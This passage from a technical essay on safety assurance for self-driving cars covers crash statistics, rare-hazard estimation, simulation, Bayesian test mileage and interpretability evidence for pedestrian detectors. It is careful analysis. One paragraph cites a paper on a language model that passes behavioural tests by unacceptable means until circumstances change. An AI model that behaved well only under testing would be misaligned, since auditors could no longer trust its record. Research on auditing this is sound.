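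The data are much more informative about other outcomes. The counts in this table follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Crashes involving Waymo | Crashes expected at the local human rate | Does the record settle the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Not reported separately | Not reported | No |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | Yes, for the streets driven so far |
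| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | Yes, for the same streets |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | Yes, allowing for some doubt about how many human crashes go unreported |
| Injury to a pedestrian | About 7 | About 93 | Yes, with the same doubt |

The conclusion about serious injuries holds even though the count is only three. The 95% interval for that count extends to nearly nine, which would still be less than a sixth of 58.

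These are a company's figures about its own product, but it calculates them from crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. Companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers read the account of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, describes this step. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other robotaxi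 companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The failure-free formula also helps interpret the results for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles without a serious crash, which supports a rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, which supports a rate below 0.35, a limit higher than the human benchmark of 0.22 there. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance on average, and about one time in seven they would have had none by chance.

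The result also depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. In a 2026 report, Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers, who are professionals. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, one incident makes up a third of the report's case. If so, leaving it out would bring the two rates roughly level. Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, which leaves fewer people in the cars who could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set them off have fallen by about as much as injuries have.

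Commentators who disagree about robotaxi safety are often talking about different outcomes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on Waymo's rate of serious injuries, which is about a tenth of the human rate, and later data support this. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, treats the question as open. It is still open for deaths, for driving in snow, which Waymo's cities rarely get, and for every company that doesn't publish its mileage.

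### Estimating what nobody has seen

Crash rates measure harm that has already happened. Under SOTIF, developers should also evaluate the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, and it would help them to know how often a car will encounter something new.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) poses the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws n balls and notes the colours. What is the probability that the next ball has a colour that has not come up yet? The Good-Turing estimate is

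M₀ ≈ Φ₁/n,

where M₀ is the combined probability of all unseen colours and Φ₁ is the number of colours drawn exactly once.

A ball's colour would be new to someone who had seen only the rest of the sample if and only if that colour occurs once. The share of such balls is Φ₁/n, which makes it a natural guess for the probability that the next draw shows a new colour. If colour x has probability p_x, the expected value of M₀ is the sum of p_x(1 − p_x)^n over all colours, while the expected value of Φ₁/n is the sum of p_x(1 − p_x)^(n−1). The corresponding terms differ only by one factor of (1 − p_x). *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the average error from this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

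Suppose a fleet records a million one-mile observations, and engineers sort each one by the kind of situation the car met. Forty kinds occur exactly once. The probability that the next mile brings a new kind is about 40 in a million, or one new kind every 25,000 miles. This rate falls as the fleet meets more kinds, because each one leaves fewer to find, so the expected number of new kinds over another 4 million miles is less than the 160 that a constant rate would give.

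This figure covers all unseen kinds together, so it gives no probability for any particular situation, such as a person in a rain cape. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) aims to overcome this limit. Most new kinds will also be harmless. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) applies the estimate to "interesting" items alone, by counting only the interesting kinds that occur once. If two of the forty kinds were hazardous, the estimate would be one new hazardous kind about every 500,000 miles, but with a count of only two, the true figure could be several times higher or lower. If none of the forty were hazardous, the estimate would be zero, and it would be safer to use the failure-free formula, which allows for up to three new hazardous encounters per million miles.

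Strict guarantees are much weaker than the estimate. General error bounds of this type shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so for a million observations they are on the order of one in a thousand, 25 times the estimate of 40 in a million. A less formal approach treats the 40 as a count that could easily have been 30 or 50, which puts the next new kind 20,000 to 33,000 miles away.

A kind seen once isn't well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations that a system has met fewer times than some threshold, which Good and Turing's method also covers. The combined probability of all kinds seen exactly once is about twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by n. If 25 kinds occurred twice in the example, that probability is 50 in a million. Adding the 40 in a million for unseen kinds gives 90 in a million, so the car meets something it has met at most once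 before on about one mile in 11,000.

All of this assumes that observations are independent and that the world stays the same. Real driving conditions cluster, so a car that meets one flooded street will probably meet another within the hour. The answer also depends on how the engineers define a kind. If they count a shrub in snow and a shrub in sunshine separately, there will be more kinds seen once and the estimate will be higher. Their categories may not match the network's, since two scenes that look alike to a person may differ in a cue that the network relies on. The count also leaves out failures that nobody notices. For example, if a detector confidently overlooks a person in a rain cape, it records an empty street.

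### Surprises and the heavy tail

In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes a related, practical measure called the surprise arrival rate, which is the number of surprises per hour or mile. A surprise is something the developers didn't know they had to handle, such as a gap in the requirements or an object missing from the operational design domain. A programming mistake doesn't count, because the developers knew what they wanted and failed to build it. The idea comes from software reliability growth models, which engineers have used for more than 40 years to project how many bugs remain based on how quickly they are finding them.

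A team that still meets a surprise every hour of testing should expect about one an hour after deployment. Thousands of hours without a surprise make hourly surprises unlikely, if the team was looking for them. Koopman therefore stresses near misses and odd but harmless behaviour. Safety driver takeovers are useful raw data, but someone has to work out which ones came from a gap in the developers' knowledge.

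Good-Turing uses the whole record to predict how often new kinds will appear. Engineers can check this prediction against the surprise arrival rate, which tracks how often new kinds actually appear. In the million-mile example, about four new kinds should appear in the next 100,000 miles. If twelve appeared, the most likely explanation would be that the roads, the car or the engineers' categories had changed.

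Fixing the hazards found in test driving can improve safety quickly or hardly at all, depending on how the risk is spread across kinds of hazard. Suppose that in each of two cities a car meets a hazard it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles, on average. The first city has ten kinds of hazard, each met once per 100,000 miles. A million test miles will almost certainly reveal all ten, about ten times each, and fixing them removes the problem. The second city has 100,000 kinds, each met once per billion miles. A million test miles will reveal about a hundred of them, nearly all only once, and fixing those hundred removes a thousandth of the risk.

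The second city has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds of hazard make up much of the total. The record would reveal this because it would contain about a hundred singletons, compared with almost none in the first city. Only data can show whether real roads resemble the second city, and the answer probably differs between a motorway and a town centre. The National Academies describe domains like driving as open worlds, in which any system will keep meeting novel objects even within its intended conditions. This makes a long tail plausible but doesn't show how much harm is in it.

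### Software updates

A clean driving record is evidence about the version of the software that produced it, and an update can make that evidence out of date. When engineers correct a line of conventional code, they can often tell which functions the change affects. But retraining a perception network on pictures of shrubs can alter any of its parameters, and the new version may recognise shrubs better and people in rain capes worse. Koopman's estimate of 20 years assumed, in Waymo's favour, that updates never introduce a new defect, which he considers unrealistic.

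A low death rate takes a long time to demonstrate. At 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. A version that stays in service for one month collects about 17 million. If it had no crashes causing serious injury or death in that time, the formula would support a rate of such crashes below 0.17 per million miles, just under the human benchmark of 0.21. If it had no deaths in that month, the formula would support only a death rate below about 16 times the human one.

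Waymo pools the results of its successive versions because, it says, splitting them up would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. Research on older safety features also pools versions. Pooling is reasonable for judging how the service has affected road safety. It is less useful to an assessor deciding on the next version, because the pooled record applies to that version only if it is at least as safe as the earlier ones in the situations that matter. Waymo addresses that question separately before each release, with a safety case and a set of readiness tests.

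### Simulation and scenario databases

Simulation addresses part of this problem because engineers can run the same situations on every new version. It can also concentrate on the few situations that matter. The failure rate per mile is the sum, over all kinds of scenario, of

(how often the scenario occurs per mile) × (how often the car fails in it).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. By the failure-free formula, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate in that scenario is below one in a thousand. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter the scenario 3,000 times on the road.

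The saving depends on both factors in the product. Testers usually need road data to estimate how often pedestrians step out from behind vans. The simulated car also has to fail when the real one would. This is a strong assumption for a learned perception system, since rendered images may lack a cue that the network uses or add one that makes the task easier. The National Academies call the resulting mismatch sim-to-real shift. Replaying real recordings partly avoids it, but once the new version steers or brakes differently, the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen. The sum also includes only listed scenarios, so an unknown one adds nothing to the calculated risk, however often it occurs.

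Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show how its system affects the rate of deaths, so it has studied them through reconstruction. It simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system would prevent many deaths that people cause. But reconstructions of human crashes do not include crashes that only a machine would have, such as one caused by mistaking a pedestrian for part of the scenery.

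Databases of test scenarios have similar gaps. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) reviewed 51 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. They describe one method that builds scenarios by systematically combining parameters, but its results depend on expert knowledge and on how the experts divide up each parameter. Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that under ISO 21448, test data should approximate the real world, but the standard gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

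Sahu and Carlan suggest measuring how many combinations of conditions the data contain. Covering every combination is rarely possible, because ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 of them. Covering every pair of values is much easier, since there are only 405. They also suggest recording which neurons are active together and searching for combinations that the test images never produced. They tried their process on a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector. Both scored worse on the enlarged test sets, so the original sets had overstated their performance. The measures still cover only the conditions that someone thought to label and the neurons that someone chose to monitor.

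Formal methods can prove that a network's output is stable under small, precisely defined changes to the pixels, but according to the National Academies they do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore still has to rely on testing.

### Is a large, well-monitored fleet enough?

Developers with large fleets have a good reply to much of this. If unknown kinds of situation were causing a lot of harm, that harm would already appear in the crash statistics. Each kind might occur only once, but their rates add up, so a car that handled them badly would crash more often. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is therefore evidence about unknown hazards as well as known ones. A network that relied on a dangerous shortcut would be unlikely to keep such a record over hundreds of millions of miles in the same conditions.

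Staged deployment limits the damage if the evidence is wrong. A company can begin with a few cars in one district and expand as the record improves. Even if the cars were ten times as deadly as the average driver, the expected number of deaths in a first stage of one million miles would be only about 0.1. Waiting also has a downside. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that cars allowed on the road early would improve faster and save more lives overall, but adds that a crash by an immature system could turn the public against the whole industry.

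Field monitoring also finds rare situations sooner as a fleet grows. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets a one-in-10-million-mile situation every two or three weeks, which engineers can then add to their tests. It meets a one-in-a-billion-mile situation about once every five years. In its June update, Waymo reported that its safety had held steady while it added airports and reached statistical significance for injuries and airbag deployments in Atlanta, where roads and traffic differ. This is some evidence that its process carries over to new places.

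For a robotaxi company that owns its cars, records every mile and can ground the fleet overnight, this may well be enough to justify gradual expansion. It is less convincing for a car sold to a million private owners in many countries, or for an aircraft that a regulator must rule on before it carries any passengers. It also depends on outsiders having access to the data. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says that the American reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

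### What testing leaves open

Even with a large fleet, careful simulation and good monitoring, a safety case that relies on test results has these gaps:

- **Unseen kinds of situation.** Testers can estimate how often new kinds will appear, and the crash record limits how much harm they cause on average. Neither reveals which situations they are or how the car will behave in any one of them.
- **Changed software.** The miles support a claim about the versions that drove them. Extending the claim to a new version needs a reason to believe that the update did no harm outside the cases that the developers retested.
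- **Changed surroundings.** The record describes the streets, weather and traffic in which the fleet collected it. A new city, a new type of vehicle or a rare situation that becomes common can raise the failure rate of a network that has not changed at all.
- **Success through shortcuts.** A correct detection counts the same whether the network responded to the person or to the crossing on which people usually walk. The record holds for as long as people and crossings go together, and it contains no warning of when they will not.

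## How an internal analysis could enter a safety argument

A developer who offers an internal analysis as evidence has to explain which claim it supports. For example, if a detector finds pedestrians equally well without its zebra-crossing feature, that result could support a claim about detecting people who cross elsewhere. Safety researchers disagree about how strong such evidence can be and whether developers need it at all.

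### Three positions on internal evidence

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that internal evidence is necessary. They worry about a large language model that produces acceptable outputs by unacceptable means. It could pass every behavioural test until circumstances change, so they want auditors to verify what happens inside it, "not just behavioral compliance". They propose that developers build models for inspection from the start, with separable modules and logs that let an auditor trace an output to the components that produced it. Certification bodies would repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version to check that those components still work as before. The argument carries over to perception because a detector that relies on a shortcut also gives right answers for the wrong reason.

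Sengupta and colleagues concede that mechanistic work takes scarce experts and a lot of computing, and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well. They add that an audit can turn into "explanation theater", a compelling story that fails under scrutiny. They say the tools and institutions for such audits do not yet exist at scale, and propose pilots on medium-sized open models. Their argument is stronger on the limits of behavioural tests than on the ability of current methods to go beyond them.

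Much of the literature on safety assurance treats internal evidence as supporting evidence. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) begin by asking who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand, and when. They offer an argument pattern, a reusable set of claims that developers adapt to their own product, whose top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its context. To support this claim, a developer argues that the method explains the right thing and is faithful, meaning that its explanations describe the computation the network performs. The developer also has to show that the explanations reach the right people at the right time and place, in a usable form.

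Ward and Habli list uses for an analysis at successive stages of a product's life. It can expose gaps in the training data, help designers improve the model, reveal weaknesses during verification, and explain individual decisions once the product is in service. None of these uses requires a complete account of the network. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for the University of York, accordingly describes interpretability as one way to provide assurance.

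Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own reasoning. The developers obtained this transparency through the system's architecture, and nobody has interpreted either network. But a correct map doesn't show how the first network produced it, so that network could be using a shortcut without anyone noticing, as SMIRK could when it outputs a correct box.

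*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not enough to assure safety. The National Academies compare explanations to debuggers, which help engineers find and repair spurious correlations but take a lot of labour.

The best case for doing without internal evidence comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in dependable systems. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they write that "testing is not enough: we need to know how the system works". Engineers can meet that standard for conventional software. For critical components, Bloomfield and Rushby require near-complete understanding, which they describe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) as infeasible for machine learning. They therefore treat the network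 as an untrusted black box and surround it with simpler components that check its output and can intervene.

Sengupta and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that good test results are not enough, but draw the opposite conclusion from this. They differ mainly on whether incomplete understanding is worth having. A dictionary that explains most of a detector's behaviour adds little if a safety argument can use a component only when engineers understand it almost completely, but it may be valuable if the argument can also use clues about where to test.

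Perception is harder to guard than most functions. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, maintain that nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned perception system, and in their 2025 paper they accept that its guard may have to use AI too. In SMIRK, for example, the radar can detect that something is in the way but not whether it is a person. If the car braked on the radar signal alone, it would stop for cylinders, so it waits for the network to agree. As a result, the whole system misses any pedestrian the network misses.

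A guard against such misses has to recognise people itself. Suppose a second network does this, and each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks will miss one pedestrian in a million. If a tenth of the first network's misses come from a weakness that the second shares, both will miss at least one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby want guards that differ from the system they monitor, and an internal analysis might help show whether two networks rely on the same cue. Counting the misses that the networks share on test images is simpler, but it covers only the situations in those images.

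### What conventional software standards require

Engineers already look inside ordinary safety-critical software. DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, and ISO 26262, the automotive standard, both call for traceability and structural coverage. Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C calls for tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 recommends the same measure most strongly at its highest integrity level.

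Coverage analysis can reveal code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer adds such a rule to a braking program, telling it to ignore anything more than two metres tall. Tests written from the requirements would probably never trigger the rule. The coverage report would show that those lines had never run, and someone would have to add a requirement, add a test or delete the code.

Trained weights offer nothing comparable. SMIRK's network performs almost the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one picture of an empty road runs nearly all its code. A rule such as "irregular and upright means pedestrian" would have no line of its own, only a pattern across many of the 7.5 million parameters, and no requirement can be traced to a particular parameter. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, conclude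 that developers cannot fully apply arguments from traceability or component-level understanding to large neural networks. They list mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence that a safety case for AI can use.

The aviation precedent supports examining a system's internals, but it also sets a standard that current methods don't meet. In both ablation and the aviation test of conditions, an engineer changes one thing and checks whether the outcome changes. But source code contains every condition to be tested, whereas a sparse autoencoder misses an unknown number of features. An analyst can therefore say that 400 features passed, but not what fraction of the detector's decision rules they represent.

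### A safety argument for the pedestrian detector

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, published reusable patterns for arguments about learned components. A much shorter argument for a detector like SMIRK's could have the top claim that, within its operational design domain, the detector misses so few pedestrians and reports so few that aren't there that the residual risk is acceptable. Four claims would support it, and each has a place for internal evidence:

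1. The developers have identified the conditions that make the detector fail, and their tests cover them. *Internal evidence could reveal new triggering conditions.*
2. The detector does not depend on cues that merely accompany pedestrians. *Internal evidence could help rule out a named shortcut.*
3. The test results also hold for conditions between the tested ones. *Internal evidence could justify the extrapolation.*
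4. The version on sale is at least as safe as the versions that produced the evidence. *Internal evidence could show what an update changed.*

Ordinary evidence, from hazard analysis to repeated tests, exists for all four, so an internal analysis must add to this evidence or replace some of the work of producing it. Safety engineers call a fact that would break a step in the argument a defeater, and each use of internal evidence has its own defeaters.

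### Finding new triggering conditions

An internal analysis needs the least proof when it is used only to suggest what to test. If the detector fails such a test, the failure enters the safety case as a test result, and nobody has to accept the analyst's account of the feature. If the analyst misread the feature, the team loses a few days of work.

The analysis would add nothing if experienced test drivers could list as many dangerous conditions in the same number of hours. Finding no new triggering condition is also much weaker evidence than finding one. It supports the first claim only if the method would probably have found an existing one, and that depends on how often the method finds known flaws.

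### Ruling out a named shortcut

The developers might want to claim that the detector doesn't rely on zebra crossings. To test this, an analyst could find a feature that is active on crossings, ablate it, and recount the boxes the detector draws around pedestrians. If the count hardly changes, the claim gains some support, unless the network also represents crossings in a second feature, in the reconstruction error or along a redundant route.

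A less obvious defeater is that a detector's reliance on a feature can vary with conditions. In daylight, the network may detect a pedestrian from the head and legs alone, so ablating the crossing feature changes nothing. At dusk, when the figure is faint, the same network may reach its confidence threshold only if there is also a crossing. An analyst who used only daylight images would clear a detector that misses people on unmarked roads in the evening. The ablation therefore has to cover the hardest images, which the team usually has the fewest of.

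As with the outline shortcut, a simpler test is to erase the crossings from photographs and see whether the boxes disappear. Internal evidence adds more when a cue is hard to edit out, such as a faint texture that a simulator leaves on every human figure. Even then, the evidence covers only the specific shortcut that someone thought to look for.

### Extrapolating between tested cases

Testers can't try every combination of conditions, but knowing how a detector works could support claims about untested combinations that a list of passed tests can't support. For example, a detector might add the strengths of a head feature and a leg feature, and draw a box when the total reaches 1.0.

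| Condition | Head feature | Leg feature | Total | Box drawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Dusk | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Rain at dusk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |

The detector passes its tests in rain and its tests at dusk. Someone who knew the mechanism would still predict a miss in rain at dusk, although the test results alone might suggest that the detector could handle both together. The same reasoning can support a safety claim. If each feature fell only to 0.6 in its bad condition, the total in rain at dusk would be 1.2, and the developers would have a reason to expect a detection before testing that combination.

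The prediction fails if combining the conditions produces a new effect. Headlights reflected on a wet road might activate a third feature that suppresses the box. Real detectors also combine far more than two features, and seldom just add them. Barez and colleagues reported explanations that account for only 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and the unexplained part can easily decide a marginal case. Developers can check the reasoning by writing down predictions for a dozen untested combinations and then testing those combinations. If even one confident prediction turned out wrong, an assessor would have good reason to doubt the others.

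### Comparing software versions

After retraining a detector on pictures of shrubs, engineers could check whether the same features still drive its decisions with about the same strength. If so, the older version's driving record would be more relevant to the new one. But sparse autoencoders do not reliably find the same features from one training run to the next, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. If engineers train a separate autoencoder on each version, a difference in the features they find may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the detectors. Using the old autoencoder on both versions avoids this problem, but it may miss features that only the new version has learned.

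An obvious alternative is to run both versions on recorded footage and examine every frame where they disagree. This finds every difference in output within the footage, including those that no feature explains, but it misses differences that occur only outside the footage. An internal comparison would therefore have to justify a claim about roads that nobody recorded.

### How prior confidence changes the miles required

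The failure-free-miles formula leaves out what developers knew about a car before it drove. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge and can quantify evidence from other sources. But it usually requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, which no assessor can honestly provide. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a conservative version for self-driving cars that requires much less prior information.

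The assessor states only a probability θ that the car's rate of fatal failures is negligible, which Zhao and colleagues' example sets at a hundred times below the human rate. The assessor doesn't specify how the remaining belief, 1 − θ, is spread over other rates. Zhao and colleagues proved that, with a clean record, the least favourable assumption places it just above the target rate p. This is because a car slightly worse than the target is unacceptable but hard to distinguish from a good one, while a far more dangerous car would soon have a fatal crash.

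A car with a negligible failure rate almost certainly completes n miles without a death, while a car with rate p does so with probability e^(−pn). By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the car is good after n clean miles is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/p,

where 19 is the ratio of 0.95 to 0.05. The next table uses the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as p, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

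| Confidence before the test (θ) | Failure-free miles needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 472 million | 118 weeks |
| 0.5 | about 270 million | 68 weeks |
| 0.8 | about 143 million | 36 weeks |
| 0.9 | about 69 million | 17 weeks |
| 0.95 | none | none |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost the same distance as the ordinary formula requires, 275 million miles, and a sceptic needs far more. The last row is correct, since someone who is already 95% confident needs no test to reach that confidence, but it also shows how a developer who exaggerates θ could argue that no road test is needed.

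A high θ shortens the test only if no deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a good car's failure rate is as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, and such a car would almost never cause a death. Their theorem implies that at θ = 0.9, a single death raises the required test distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The ordinary method requires about 435 million miles after one death.

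### What could justify a higher θ

The formula also gives the number of miles that any new piece of evidence saves. This number is ln(L)/p, where L is the probability of the evidence if the car is good, divided by its probability if the car is bad.

Suppose an audit of the network's internals passes 90% of good cars and 10% of bad ones. Then L is 9, and a pass would raise θ from 0.5 to 0.9 and save about 200 million miles. If the audit passed half of the bad cars, L would be only 1.8 and the saving about 54 million miles. The audit's value depends mostly on how rarely it passes a bad car, so a measured detection rate is the most useful thing an analyst could supply. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting flaws in networks and having analysts search for them. The analysts would have to find 29 out of 29 planted flaws to show with 95% confidence that the method finds more than 90% of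 such flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise in training.

Even a perfect audit of perception could contribute only a limited amount, because θ refers to the whole car. If half of the bad cars were bad because of their planning software or brakes, an audit that caught every perception flaw would still pass that half. L could therefore not exceed 2, which is equivalent to about 64 million miles of driving.

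Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from how many earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification proved free of dangerous faults after long service. Nobody has such a record for internal analyses of perception networks. Zhao and colleagues justify their own θ = 0.9 with the example of a car whose learned core is backed by simple, conventional safety channels, which engineers can verify by established methods. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby's guards are therefore a better reason for a high θ than anything an analyst can find in the network, at least for functions that a simple channel can take over. Zhao and colleagues also allow for evidence about the learned functions where it exists.

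Their method can also estimate how many miles of driving a comparison between versions could replace. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, with θ at 0.9, and the developers have retrained it to produce version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. An internal comparison that could raise this confidence from 80% to 99% would therefore reduce the requirement by roughly 150 million miles. It would have to show that retraining did no net harm, including in rare situations that are absent from the footage, and finding similar features in both versions is far from enough to show that.

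### Proofs built on an understanding of the mechanism

A mathematical proof would avoid disputes over θ for whatever it covered. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to turn an understanding of a network into a guarantee of its accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

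The obvious method of proof is to run a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which is exact but impractical for anything larger. The team therefore worked out how the networks solve the task. A network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number that receives the most. Using part of this mechanism, the team proved that checking sequences with at most three different numbers was enough. Using more of it made the proofs shorter still.

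| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement based on which parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls because the researcher must assume in a proof that whatever the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect, whereas an ordinary ablation would replace that part with zero or an average. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore a test of faithfulness that doesn't depend on how persuasive the explanation sounds.

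Worst-case assumptions accumulate, however. When the team simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The networks in the study have one layer, while SMIRK's has 191. If a worst-case assumption let an error grow by 10% in each layer, the error would be about 80 million times larger by the end. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

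They suggest relaxing the worst case to a typical case, in which the leftover errors are treated as unrelated noise unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Sengupta and colleagues point to 2024 work by Jacob Hilton that combines formal verification with heuristic explanations of this type. The result would be an estimate instead of a proof. The assumption is risky for perception because a shortcut can make errors occur together, and treating them as unrelated noise would then be misleading.

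### Proofs of ordinary software and the specification problem

Proofs about conventional programs have advanced much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Gross and Agrawal are among its authors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that, within a model of the processor and operating system, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего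 ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Each of these proofs relies on a definite specification. "The program does not crash" means the same thing for every library, whatever the library is for. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of its format. Developers of a detector could use the first kind of specification to prove that the software always finishes in time and never reports a box outside the image. Those properties are worth having, but a detector that missed every pedestrian could satisfy both. To use the second kind, the developers would need a written definition of a pedestrian, comparable to RFC 1950's description of the format, and learned perception has no such definition.

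Gross and colleagues' method has the same requirement, because their theorem needs a probability distribution over inputs, each paired with the right answer. This is trivial for four numbers, where the right answer is the largest. For road scenes, developers could use their labelled images, but a proof about those images would show no more than testing the system on them. To go further, they would need a mathematical description of all the scenes the car might meet. The National Academies note that simple changes to an image often cannot describe shifts such as a change in the weather. They see promise in generative models that learn what such shifts look like, though the guarantee would then depend on how accurately the generative model represents them.

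Interpretability could supply some of the missing vocabulary. In principle, a developer could try to prove that no value of the crossing feature changes whether the detector draws a box. This is a precise statement about numbers, but an analyst has to look at images to determine whether the feature stands for crossings. Any mistake in that judgment would carry over to conclusions about crossings drawn from the proof, even if a machine had checked the proof.

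If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, the lack of a specification will account for more of the difficulty of certification. An internal analysis could help by making the implicit specification in the training data explicit enough to criticise. For example, if it showed that a detector treats a pedestrian as a head above two moving legs, an assessor with no knowledge of neural networks could ask whether the detector would recognise a wheelchair user, a child in a pushchair, or someone who has fallen in the road.

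## Experiments that audit image recognition networks

Some researchers have tried to list what a trained vision network responds to and compare that with what it should respond to. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that classify photographs and skin lesions. The preprint was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025). Other groups, mostly in Germany, have looked for representations of body parts in networks that detect pedestrians.

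### How SemanticLens describes a neuron

The main network in the SemanticLens study is ResNet50v2, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each neuron in a late layer, the team finds the 30 test photographs that activate it most strongly and crops each one to the part that triggers the neuron. If the crops all show palm fronds, the neuron probably responds to palm trees.

Nobody has time to look at the crops for thousands of neurons, so the team passes them to a second network. This network is a version of CLIP, a type of model trained on pictures and their captions. It turns pictures and text into points in the same space, so that a photograph of a palm tree lands near the words "palm tree". The average position of a neuron's 30 crops, θ, represents the neuron. Its match with a description at position v is

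a = s(v, θ) − s(v₀, θ),

where s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and v₀ is the position of an empty description. The subtraction removes the similarity that any text at all would have. People write one list of valid descriptions and one of spurious ones, and each neuron gets its best score on each list.

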